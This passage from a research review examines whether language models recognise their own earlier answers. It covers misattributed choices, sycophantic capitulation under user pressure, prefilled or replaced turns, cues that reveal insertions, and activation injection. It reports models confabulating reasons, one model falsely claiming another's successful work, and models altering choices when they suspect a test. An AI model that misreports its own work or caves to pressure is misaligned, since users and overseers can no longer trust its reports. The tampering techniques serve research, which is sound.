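In the main experiment, nine models accepted at most 1.5% of the misattributions, and the other six accepted between 4.1% and 33.0%. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models. (Wu left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had added a false attribution to their pressure condition.)

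The lowest rates are less precise than they look. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the models tested, classified whether each reply accepted the false statement. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reclassified the replies to misattribution, it agreed in 95.8% of cases. Because the two classifiers disagreed on about 4% of these replies, it is hard to distinguish a model that accepts 1% of misattributions from one that accepts 4%. This disagreement is too small to explain a rate of 33%.

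Models that gave in to pressure may still have identified their earlier choice correctly, because a user who asks a model to reconsider is inviting a new judgement. Wu makes this point too, arguing that models that reliably corrected the calm misattributions must have been able to find their earlier choice, even though they gave up the same preferences under pressure.

**Sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with the user against its own earlier judgement, is therefore also a rival explanation for the accepted misattributions. A model could detect that the user has its choice wrong and go along with it anyway, as some people in the photograph experiment did when they noticed a swap. In terms of the threshold rule for reporting swaps, a model that reads its own earlier answer has about as much evidence of a mistake as it could get. If it still doesn't object, sycophancy is a better explanation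 than weak evidence.

### When the transcript holds only a label

Wu ran another version in which the model's first reply contained only a label, such as "Choice: B". Acceptance of misattributions rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. Six models detected nearly all misattributions whether or not their first reply included reasons. The largest reported increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract describes acceptance as surging from near zero to over 50%. That fits DeepSeek-R1, but 11 of the 15 models showed no significant increase.

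Wu concludes that some models detect misattributions by shallow text matching, comparing the user's statement with the reasons in their earlier reply, while others reread the two answers. But even without the reasons, the earlier reply still contained the letter B, which is all a model needs to detect by text matching that "you preferred Response A" is false. If anything, the label should be easier to find without a paragraph of argument around it. The models that did well without reasons could also have relied on the label, so their success doesn't show that they reread the answers.

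The results show that having reasons in the transcript helps some models object. A model may find it harder to disown a paragraph in favour of B than a single letter. It might also treat a B without reasons as a mistake that the user is correcting, or treat the request to explain what makes A stronger as a writing task. DeepSeek-R1 may have been especially affected because it reasons at length before answering and Wu removed this reasoning, so the label-only transcript contained nothing about why it had chosen B.

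In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) made a related comparison with newer models. They asked models to judge whether an action in a short moral story was wrong, then replayed each conversation with and without one line of disagreement from the user to measure that line's effect. In some replays, the model's earlier turn contained only a verdict, and in others it also contained reasons the same model had generated.

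When the user stated the opposite opinion, having reasons in the earlier turn reduced the opinion's effect by only 3.1 percentage points on average across nine models. The reduction was 6.3 points among the five models that the user's opinion clearly affected when the earlier turn held only a verdict. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction. This suggests that the length and form of the earlier reply matter more than its arguments, which would be unexpected if models were checking the user's claim against their reasons. But the users in this experiment disagreed with the verdict and did not misreport it, so the result may not apply to misattribution.

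### What the control condition rules out

Models sometimes change their answers just because someone asks again. Wu's control condition accounts for this by keeping the friendly wording and the request for further reasons but leaving out the false label. If models switched sides as often without the label as with it, the label would have had no effect.

The control, in which the user's statement is true, cannot separate self-knowledge from deference, because a model that checks its earlier answer and a model that believes whatever the user says will both agree. Distinguishing the two models requires false statements about other things in the transcript. For example, the user could say that a colleague preferred Response A when the transcript clearly states that the colleague preferred B. If a model accepted such statements as often as it accepted false statements about its own choice, its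 failure would not be specific to knowledge of what it had chosen.

A model that can correct a false statement by looking up its last reply might do much worse if the choice were further back in the conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families could tell their own words from the user's. The models either repeated a word the user supplied or generated one themselves, then said where it had come from.

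The models identified all of their own words when asked immediately. When asked only after a whole series of words, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, an average of 57%, which is not much better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B was also among the models Wu tested, and Wu always asked about the reply immediately before.

Wu also reports that models accepted misattributions more often when their initial preference was weak, meaning that they had picked the answer human annotators rejected. But a model can disagree with annotators and still be sure of its choice. Huang and Zhang measured uncertainty more directly by asking a model the same question 21 times. Across ten models, a user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when at least four of the 21 answers differed from the rest than when all of them agreed. It is plausible that uncertainty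 also makes models more likely to accept misattributions, but Wu's measure doesn't show this.

### Holding on to an answer shown as one's own

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models' own earlier answers matter a lot, so models don't simply agree with whoever spoke last. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model released by Google in 2025. The model answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities and could then change each answer.

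The second message either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also described advice from a fictional language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. With the advice blanked out, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

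Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the letter it had written. They gave it an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of the correct ones, so its answers still depended on the question.

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the preference for the earlier answer had disappeared. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if it regards the answer as its own. However, the message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the message about Gemma's own answer included no such remark. Some of the difference may come from that remark.

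Wu credited models with a choice they had not made. Kumaran and colleagues did the reverse, attributing Gemma's own choice to another model. Gemma's behaviour changed accordingly, so a user's statement about who gave an answer can affect how a model treats it.

Gemma was also far too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

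(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, Gemma's confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. When its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma usually switched even if the adviser was only 50% accurate, which makes the advice uninformative.

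Supporting advice had only about 1.1 times the effect it should have had. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. That depends on how one defines sycophancy, and the advice came from another model, not the user. But the preference for a visible answer points to a second influence, which works against deference. Deference and this preference conflict in Wu's misattribution test, where the transcript contains the model's own choice of B and the user says it was A.

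### Stated and real authorship

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models also rate their own work more favourably. They tested ten models, the newest from 2025. In one task, a model wrote a fix for a software problem and then rated how likely the fix was to be correct. It gave the rating either in the same conversation or in a new one, where the user presented the code without saying that the model had written it.

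When GPT-5 rated code in new conversations, a randomly chosen piece of working code would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of failing code about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated its own code in the turn after writing it, mainly because it gave failing code higher ratings. The figure stayed at 99% when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as if it were Claude's own earlier reply. In a multiple-choice task, models similarly raised their rating of an option after choosing it.

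Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. This seems to conflict with the Gemma result, where a sentence about authorship removed the whole effect. The two results may be compatible if a sentence can make a model treat an answer in its own turn as someone else's but cannot easily make it treat text from the user as its own. The tasks also differ in that a software fix may contain signs of which model wrote it, while a single letter does not.

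### Newer models and a false history they cannot check

No published study appears to have repeated Wu's test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), which tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. Wang and Koch first measured which position on a seven-point scale each model favoured on each dilemma. They then presented the dilemma again with a line such as "Note that your previous answer was X", where X was a position the model had not favoured. In other versions, they attributed X to the user or to another AI. They counted the model as adopting X if it then gave X a higher probability than its original position.

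| Model | X was its own answer | X was the user's answer | X was another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models were much more resistant. When the line attributed X to the model itself, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%, GPT-5.4-mini in 20% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. Phi-4, a small model from 2024, adopted it in only 18%, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. All five still adopted a position more often when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another AI, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

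Wang and Koch attribute most of this effect to the word "your". With GPT-4o, removing "your" lowered the rate from 80.6% to 13.3%, and removing "Note that" instead lowered it to 24.2%, so the effect on this model depended on both. Qwen-3.7-Max was affected by "your" alone, and the wording made almost no difference to GPT-5.4.

Unlike Wu's models, these models had no record of their real answer to check. A model that accepts the user's claim about a conversation it can't see isn't overlooking anything. It could still question the claim if the answer differs from the one it would give now, but that difference is much weaker evidence than a written record of its choice.

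Wang and Koch also added an argument for the model's original position. Most models still favoured X in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it before. Wang and Koch compare this to people's commitment to past decisions, but each test started afresh and repeated the false line, so the models were not defending a position they remembered adopting.

Resistance to open pressure also varies among newer models. Huang and Zhang tested 11 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5-mini's verdicts by 38.1 points but did not shift Claude Opus 5's at all. Challenging an answer without stating an opinion shifted GPT-5-mini's verdicts by only 4.7 points. The same challenge shifted Claude Haiku 4.5's by 21.7 points, more than the 13.1 points the opposing opinion shifted them. Wu's pressure message combined an opinion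 with a request to reconsider, so its 91.4% median is not a general measure of sycophancy, even for the models Wu tested.

A changed answer may also be an improvement. Huang and Zhang gave some models arithmetic problems, whose answers could be checked. When pressured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended up correct under most forms of pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often switched without showing any work, and was more likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion. Wu's pairs of answers have no agreed correct choice, so it is harder to tell whether a model that argues for the other answer has reconsidered the pair or given in to the user.

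## Replacing a model's earlier reply with one it did not write

When Wu misinformed models about their choices, the real choices were still in the transcript for the models to find. Replacing a turn removes that record, so the model can only judge whether the reply looks like something it would have written. Wang and colleagues tested whether models can do this in their study of prefills, using harmless questions about preferences.

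### Questions with a predictable answer

The researchers had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions such as "Tea or coffee?", avoiding politics, ethics and anything with a factual answer. Removing near-duplicates left 1,527. GPT-5 then rephrased each question seven times, each time pressing for a definite choice. A question stayed in a model's test only if the model gave the same answer to all seven versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 652 questions and DeepSeek V3 for 346.

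This filter lets the experimenter say that an inserted answer contradicts the model's preference. But the researchers infer that preference from seven other conversations, which the model cannot see. The model never states it in the conversation that follows, whereas participants in the card experiment pointed at a face. The model therefore has no earlier choice to remember, and it can detect an insertion only by recognising that it did not write the text.

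Wang and colleagues inserted text in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** A few sentences of deliberation that lean towards one option and break off mid-sentence. The model continues from there.
- **Start of the answer:** An unfinished opening of 15 to 30 words that favours one option.
- **Earlier turn:** A complete reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

In the main comparison, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, but in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which option to argue for. Some insertions opposed the model's usual preference and others supported it. Both kinds came from outside the conversation, so the supporting ones help to show whether the model recognises inserted text or only flags opinions it doesn't hold. Unaltered replies served as controls.

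After the model's final answer, the researchers told it that someone might have tampered with its replies and asked whether it had written all of the text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. This question measures retrospective detection, much like the interview at the end of the 2005 experiment. The study also used GPT-5 to judge whether the final answer had departed from the inserted position. Wang and colleagues call such a departure resistance. After an opposing insertion, resistance usually means that the model returned to its own preference.

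Eight models, released between late 2024 and late 2025, had enough stable preferences to take part. (The caption of one chart says nine, but the tables list eight.)

### Flagging an insertion and going back on it

Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an untouched reply, so for edited reasoning its balanced accuracy was

(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

An appendix gives 72% for what appears to be the same test. If there were no false alarms, that would mean a detection rate of 44%, so these figures are uncertain by several points.

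The table shows how often Opus 4.5 flagged opposing insertions and how often it returned to its usual preference:

| Place of the insertion | Flagged | Flagged, but kept the inserted choice | Returned without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

How often the model flagged inserted text is an unreliable measure of how much the text affected it. The model flagged text most often in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, but at the start of the answer it usually did so only after going along with the text. When the text was in an earlier turn, the model seldom flagged it but returned to its own preference in about a third of cases.

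The correlation of 0.08 between the two measures is based on average rates across models, places and directions, so the measures could still be related within individual conversations. For edited reasoning, the figures for Opus 4.5 imply that it returned to its preference in about 68% of the cases it flagged and 38% of those it didn't. At the start of the answer, the shares were nearly equal, at about 20% and 18%.

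Even when a model notices the tampering and returns to its original position, the noticing may not have caused the return. The model answers the question about tampering last, when it can see both the inserted position and its own final answer. If these conflict, it can infer that someone tampered with the transcript. Half of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging an earlier turn cited such a contradiction.

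The model may also have formed the same preference again. When Wang and colleagues tested questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, it returned to its preference less often, but its detection rate hardly changed. Inserted replies that support the model's preference can't show whether it returned to that preference because it noticed the insertion, since a model that discarded the inserted text and decided again would still agree with it.

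Some returns to the model's usual choice look very much like confabulation. In one example, the inserted reply chooses a manicured lawn, but Opus 4.5 usually chooses a wildflower garden. When the user asks for a final answer, it switches to the wildflowers and explains that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It doesn't flag the insertion, and it gives a reason for an answer that it never produced.

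Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a better detector than Opus 4.5. It flagged 89% of opposing insertions in its reasoning and 66% at the start of its answers, with false alarm rates of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none.

### Writing style as a giveaway

Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the text in their own words while keeping the arguments, to separate the style of an insertion from its position. The table shows the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%.

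| Model | Opposing position: flagging | Opposing position: departing from the text | Another model's style: flagging | Another model's style: departing from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 (not significant) | 6.5 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

For the Claude models, style affected flagging much more than the position did. The position had a very large effect on whether they departed from the inserted text, but style had little consistent effect on this. Style made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's flagging.

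Opus 4.5 flagged some of the supporting insertions but none of the untouched replies, so it was not just flagging unwelcome opinions. If it flagged 35% of opposing insertions, an odds ratio of 1.7 implies that it flagged about 24% of supporting ones.

But the models seem to have recognised the insertions mostly by their style. In another test, the researchers showed the tested model five of its own replies before asking it to write the insertions, so that it could imitate them. Opus 4.5's detection rate then fell from 34% to 6% for insertions in its reasoning, from 35% to zero for those at the start of its answer, and from 9% to zero for those in earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. The rates fell even though the inserted opinions were as contrary as before. The original insertions probably sounded odd because the instructions for writing them asked for features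 such as hedging and self-questioning.

Style can help a model recognize that it did not write a reply, but this tells us little about whether the model knows what it would have chosen. Similarly, a participant in a choice blindness experiment could notice a swapped card because it is printed on different paper, without remembering the face they chose.

Models also differ in how odd an inserted reply must look before they object. When the researchers had the insertions rewritten in pirate dialect, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.7% of them and Opus 4.5 flagged 93.2%. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076, and Qwen3-Coder flagged 0.1%. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of insertions in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 95.7% of those in a cutesy internet style. Models that rarely objected to a style may have taken it as a role they were supposed to play.

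### The reasons models give for flagging text

Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for flagging insertions. When its reasoning had been edited, Opus 4.5 cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly the visible marker at the start of the reasoning. The marker was there because the researchers could not write in Claude's hidden reasoning, so they opened a reasoning block in the visible answer. Opus 4.5 said it would not normally open one for a casual question.

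That reason is sensible, but it may not be how Opus 4.5 detected the insertion. The paper includes two untouched replies from this condition, and both contain the same marker. If the other untouched replies did too, the marker cannot explain why Opus 4.5 flagged only the edited ones. The model's explanation would then be plausible but ungrounded, even though its verdict was correct.

At the start of the answer, 77% of explanations cited a mismatch in voice, and 57% cited something Opus 4.5 said it would not claim. For example, it flagged a stated preference for chewy gummies because it has no experience of taste. Any reader who knows that an AI wrote the reply could make the same inference.

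### Asking more pointedly, or warning the model first

Detection depends heavily on how the researcher asks about tampering. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 only whether it had written every word, without mentioning insertions, it was worse at detecting them in all three places. When they kept the standard question but let it reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing edits to its reasoning rose from 72% to 96%, and it detected up to 95% of the insertions. If the 96% and 95% figures describe the same trials, the false alarm rate was about 3%, so the model was not just answering "not me" more often.

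With the standard question, Opus 4.5 detected tampering in earlier turns at close to chance. Its balanced accuracy rose to between 69% and 72% when it could reason or when the question listed signs of tampering, such as unfamiliar phrasing or an unlikely opinion. The low rates in the main comparison therefore understate what it can detect. But a model that follows such a list is checking the text against a description of itself, which may not require any record of how it produced the text.

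Warning Opus 4.5 before the conversation raised its detection of opposing insertions by 24 to 28 percentage points and its rate of returning to its own preference by 17 to 45 points. Some of the second increase probably came from the model following instructions, because the warning told it not to let foreign content steer it. The warning also raised the share of genuine earlier answers that the model abandoned, from 1% to 12%.

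False alarms on the detection question stayed low. As with the students who met an incompetent helper, this doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 became better at telling foreign text from its own or just more likely to object.

### Claiming successful work and spotting hidden tags

In the preference test, the researchers control where the foreign text goes and what it argues for. Ordinary transcripts contain many more clues about who wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore had six models fix software bugs, carry out harmless tasks with tools, and chat with a simulated user. They then showed each model its own transcripts and those of other models, always presented as its own earlier turns, and asked whether it had written them.

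The table gives the balanced accuracy of three models when asked a plain question and when asked one that listed signs of tampering. The controls for the Claude models excluded transcripts by other Claude models.

| Model | Software, plain question | Software, detailed question | Chat, plain question | Chat, detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
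| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |

A general ability to recognise one's own writing should not disappear when the task changes from software to chat. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on clues specific to each kind of transcript, and identified two such clues.

Success is one factor in whether a model claims a transcript as its own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim software transcripts in which the fix had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed one successful fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done the work.

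A model that labels every success as its own and every failure as another model's can score above chance without recognizing its own work. Suppose its own attempts succeed 70% of the time and other models' attempts succeed 40% of the time. It would correctly label 70% of its own attempts and 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only transcripts with the same outcome.

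The other clue was a hidden formatting tag. Inspect, the software that ran the tests, stored an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages and sometimes added it to the text as a tag when reloading the messages from its logs. The researchers could not see the tags in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested models received them. Opus 4.5 correctly said that it had not written one message, but it cited a tag as evidence, which was unrelated to the writing.

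Removing the tags lowered Opus 4.5's "attribution rate" on chat transcripts from 34% to 10%. The paper doesn't define this rate, but it is probably the share of transcripts the model disowned. On software transcripts, the rate rose from 43% with the tags to 51% without them, but each group had only 47 transcripts. Anyone running such a test should inspect the exact text sent to the model, because the on-screen version may omit some of it.

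### When nobody asks about the replaced turn

In these transcript tests, each model had produced a different set of transcripts, so some models may have had an easier task. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which 14 models all judged the same conversations. They took 198 conversations from public collections and made 14 versions of each, or 2,772 items in all. In most versions, they replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source, and in the others they left it unchanged. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely the turn was to have come from a different source than the assistant's other turns.

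The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one. Random guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored highest at 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76 and Opus 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they tended to rate the replaced turns as less suspicious than the originals.

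AUROC avoids having to choose a rating above which the model counts as objecting. But the test has little to do with self-knowledge, because the tested model had not written the original turns either. It only had to detect that one turn didn't match the others. Six of the tested models had also supplied replacement text, and it made little difference which of the six had written a given replacement, so a model apparently detected its own text about as easily as another model's.

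Wang and colleagues then asked the models simply to continue the conversations. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so clearly. In one casual conversation about crime figures in Richmond, Virginia, the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns with a long, formal list. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% probability that this turn came from a different source. When asked to continue the conversation, it adopted the list's formal style without mentioning the turn.

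This resembles covert detection, but the model may not have detected anything until the researchers asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey found some evidence for this in Llama-3.1-70B, which could reliably report short inserted openings in five of eight subject areas. They could reverse its verdict by changing part of its stored activity after it had finished answering, so the model seems to make the relevant comparison only when it is about to give a verdict.

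The same study found that models also respond to foreign text without being asked about it. Five older models each read answers to the same 20 questions, some their own and some by the other models. Each was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) proposes that a model can recognise foreign text by how surprising the text is to it. But in Llama-3.1-70B, changing only the internal traces of surprise did not affect the model's explicit verdict on whether the text was its own. A researcher could therefore find signs that a model processes an inserted reply differently, even though these signs don't affect what it says about the reply.

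Wang and colleagues conclude that some models have substantial awareness of insertions. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers, called the ability inconsistent and shallow. The evidence supports both descriptions, since some models can detect a large share of insertions when asked, but much of that detection disappears when the inserted text matches the model's own style.

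### Newer models and the label on a message

A model may also accept an inserted turn because the transcript labels it as the model's own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated this effect by placing identical text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system (the developer's instructions) and asking 25 open-weight models who had written it.

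Seven models, including gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3-Flash, identified messages as their own when the messages were labelled that way. Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 77% that it had written the text when the text was labelled as its own, and at most 7% otherwise. The label was enough whether or not the model had written the text. In a replaced-turn test, the label therefore gives such a model strong apparent evidence that the inserted reply is its own, and the model will object only if the reply's style or content outweighs the label.

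The other 18 models did not reliably accept messages as their own, even when the messages were labeled as theirs. Such a model might answer "not me" about a replaced turn for reasons unrelated to the replacement.

Newer models may also be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic audit which found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Suspecting a test is different from detecting foreign text, but the two could be hard to tell apart in a model's answers. A model that suspects a test might answer "not me" because the question sounds like part of one.

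Because the latest Claude models don't accept prefills at the end of the transcript, researchers can repeat only the tests that replace earlier turns. Replacing an earlier turn may also remove the model's genuine reasoning from later turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, models from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards can use a block of earlier reasoning only if nothing before it has changed. By default, this check applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026. If an experimenter edits a turn before the block, the interface either rejects the request or drops that block and any later reasoning. If the reasoning is dropped, the experimenter needs to compare the edited transcripts with controls that also lack it. Otherwise, the model could detect the edit from the missing reasoning.

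## Changing a model's internal state along with its words

When a model disowns a reply that someone else inserted, it may be comparing the reply with a record of what it was about to say, or it may be reading the transcript as an outsider would and judging that the reply looks wrong. Rewriting the text can't show which it is doing, because the model recomputes its activations from whatever text it receives. In experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey instead kept the text fixed and changed the activations.

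### The "bread" experiment

The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asks what word it thinks about when reading it. The experimenter writes the model's reply, "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident, and models usually answer that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeats the conversation with the same transcript, but adds the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence. The model now says more often that it meant to say "bread".

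Lindsey calls this technique concept injection. A model computes its activations layer by layer, and those at one layer make up its state there. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the state at one layer just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. What remains is mostly specific to bread. The injection adds it to the model's state at each token of the sentence:

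new state = old state + strength × (state for "bread" − average state for other words)

The experiment covered nine Claude models released in 2024 and 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, and tried five injection strengths at layers throughout each model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the tested model disowned the word in each answer.

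To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, Lindsey ran a control that injected a random word instead of the one in the reply. The matching word reduced disavowals by more. In another control, Lindsey injected "bread" only while Opus 4.1 read the follow-up question. This did not have a similar effect, so the concept has to be present before the reply, not just active when the model answers the follow-up question.

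The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. In Opus 4.1 it appeared only in a certain range of layers and peaked slightly past the middle of the model. Lindsey compared the models at the layer and strength that worked best for each. This probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

### What the fixed transcript rules out

Lindsey's experiment is like swapping the card and also editing the participant's memory to match. The words are identical with and without the injection, so the changed answer must come from the changed activations. The model can't be relying only on how odd "bread" looks, or on the kind of style mismatch that gave away many of Wang and colleagues' insertions.

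By Lindsey's definition, the model's claim that it meant to say "bread" is grounded in its earlier internal state, because a different state led to a different answer. But the claim is false, since the experimenter wrote the word. A grounded report can therefore be wrong if someone has tampered with the state it depends on.

It is less clear what the model relies on. The injected pattern might act like a record of planning to say "bread", or it might make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the reply looks like a natural association. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, which suggests that it did not read "bread" as part of the sentence. But a model could do that and still associate the sentence with bread. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in this task because the user asked for whatever word came to mind.

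Asvin G. and Lindsey later used activations from real prompts instead of a constructed pattern. They made Llama-3.1-70B deny writing its own text, and also made it claim text that they had supplied. For example, they asked the model to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". Across five subject areas, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had supplied the opening. They then replaced the stored activations over the user's question with those from a request to describe the supplied topic, such as haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth.

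This change is much larger than one would expect from noise, and the text of the answer was again the same. However, the new activations also carried the content of a different question, so the model may have judged "Haggis is" a sensible way to answer a request about haggis, without consulting any plan of its own.

### Asking directly about an injected thought

Lindsey also asked models directly whether they could detect an injection. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model answers coherently, claims to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly. The claim must come first because the injection could otherwise make the model start talking about bread, and the model could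 then infer from its own words that something was wrong.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the standard Claude models produced no false positives in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate is zero, the balanced accuracy is (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%. This is a conservative estimate of detection because the 20% excludes trials in which the model detected something but named the wrong concept.

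An injection can influence a model's answer even when the model fails to report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one model denied detecting any thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, models tended to talk only about the injected concept or produce garbled text.

In the direct test, Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Injections at that depth had no effect in the "bread" experiment, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms to detect an injected thought and to judge whether it meant to say a word. Passing one test therefore doesn't show that a model has the ability measured by the other.

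### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the direct test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They separated claims to detect an injection from correct identifications of the concept:

| Model | Detected, best layer | Named correctly, best layer | False alarms |
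|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen's best layers for detecting and for naming were also far apart, at layers 30 and 70.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (75%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. They conclude that the models register an anomaly and then guess at its content. On this view, the models answer correctly because the injection tends to make them talk about the concept, not because they recognise it.

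Two further experiments support this account. In one, the experimenters replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4 points. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, even though the strange word appeared in its own turn. In the other experiment, naming became much worse when the injection stopped before the model began to answer.

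The wrong answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come only from trials in which the model failed to identify the concept, and so can't rule out that it sometimes recognises the content in other trials. But Lederman and Mahowald show that a model can correctly report that something is there without correctly identifying it, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson argued about people.

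The "bread" experiment is harder to explain this way. An alarm that ignores content should respond about equally to injections of "bread" and "trumpets", but the matching word had a greater effect. Some part of the model must be comparing the earlier activations with the content of the reply. This could still be a simple check of whether two patterns match, as Lindsey suggests, and the model may have no general ability to examine its own thoughts.

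### A readiness to say yes

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Control trials with nothing injected can't reveal this, because the bias would appear only during an injection. Lindsey therefore injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make the model say yes more often.

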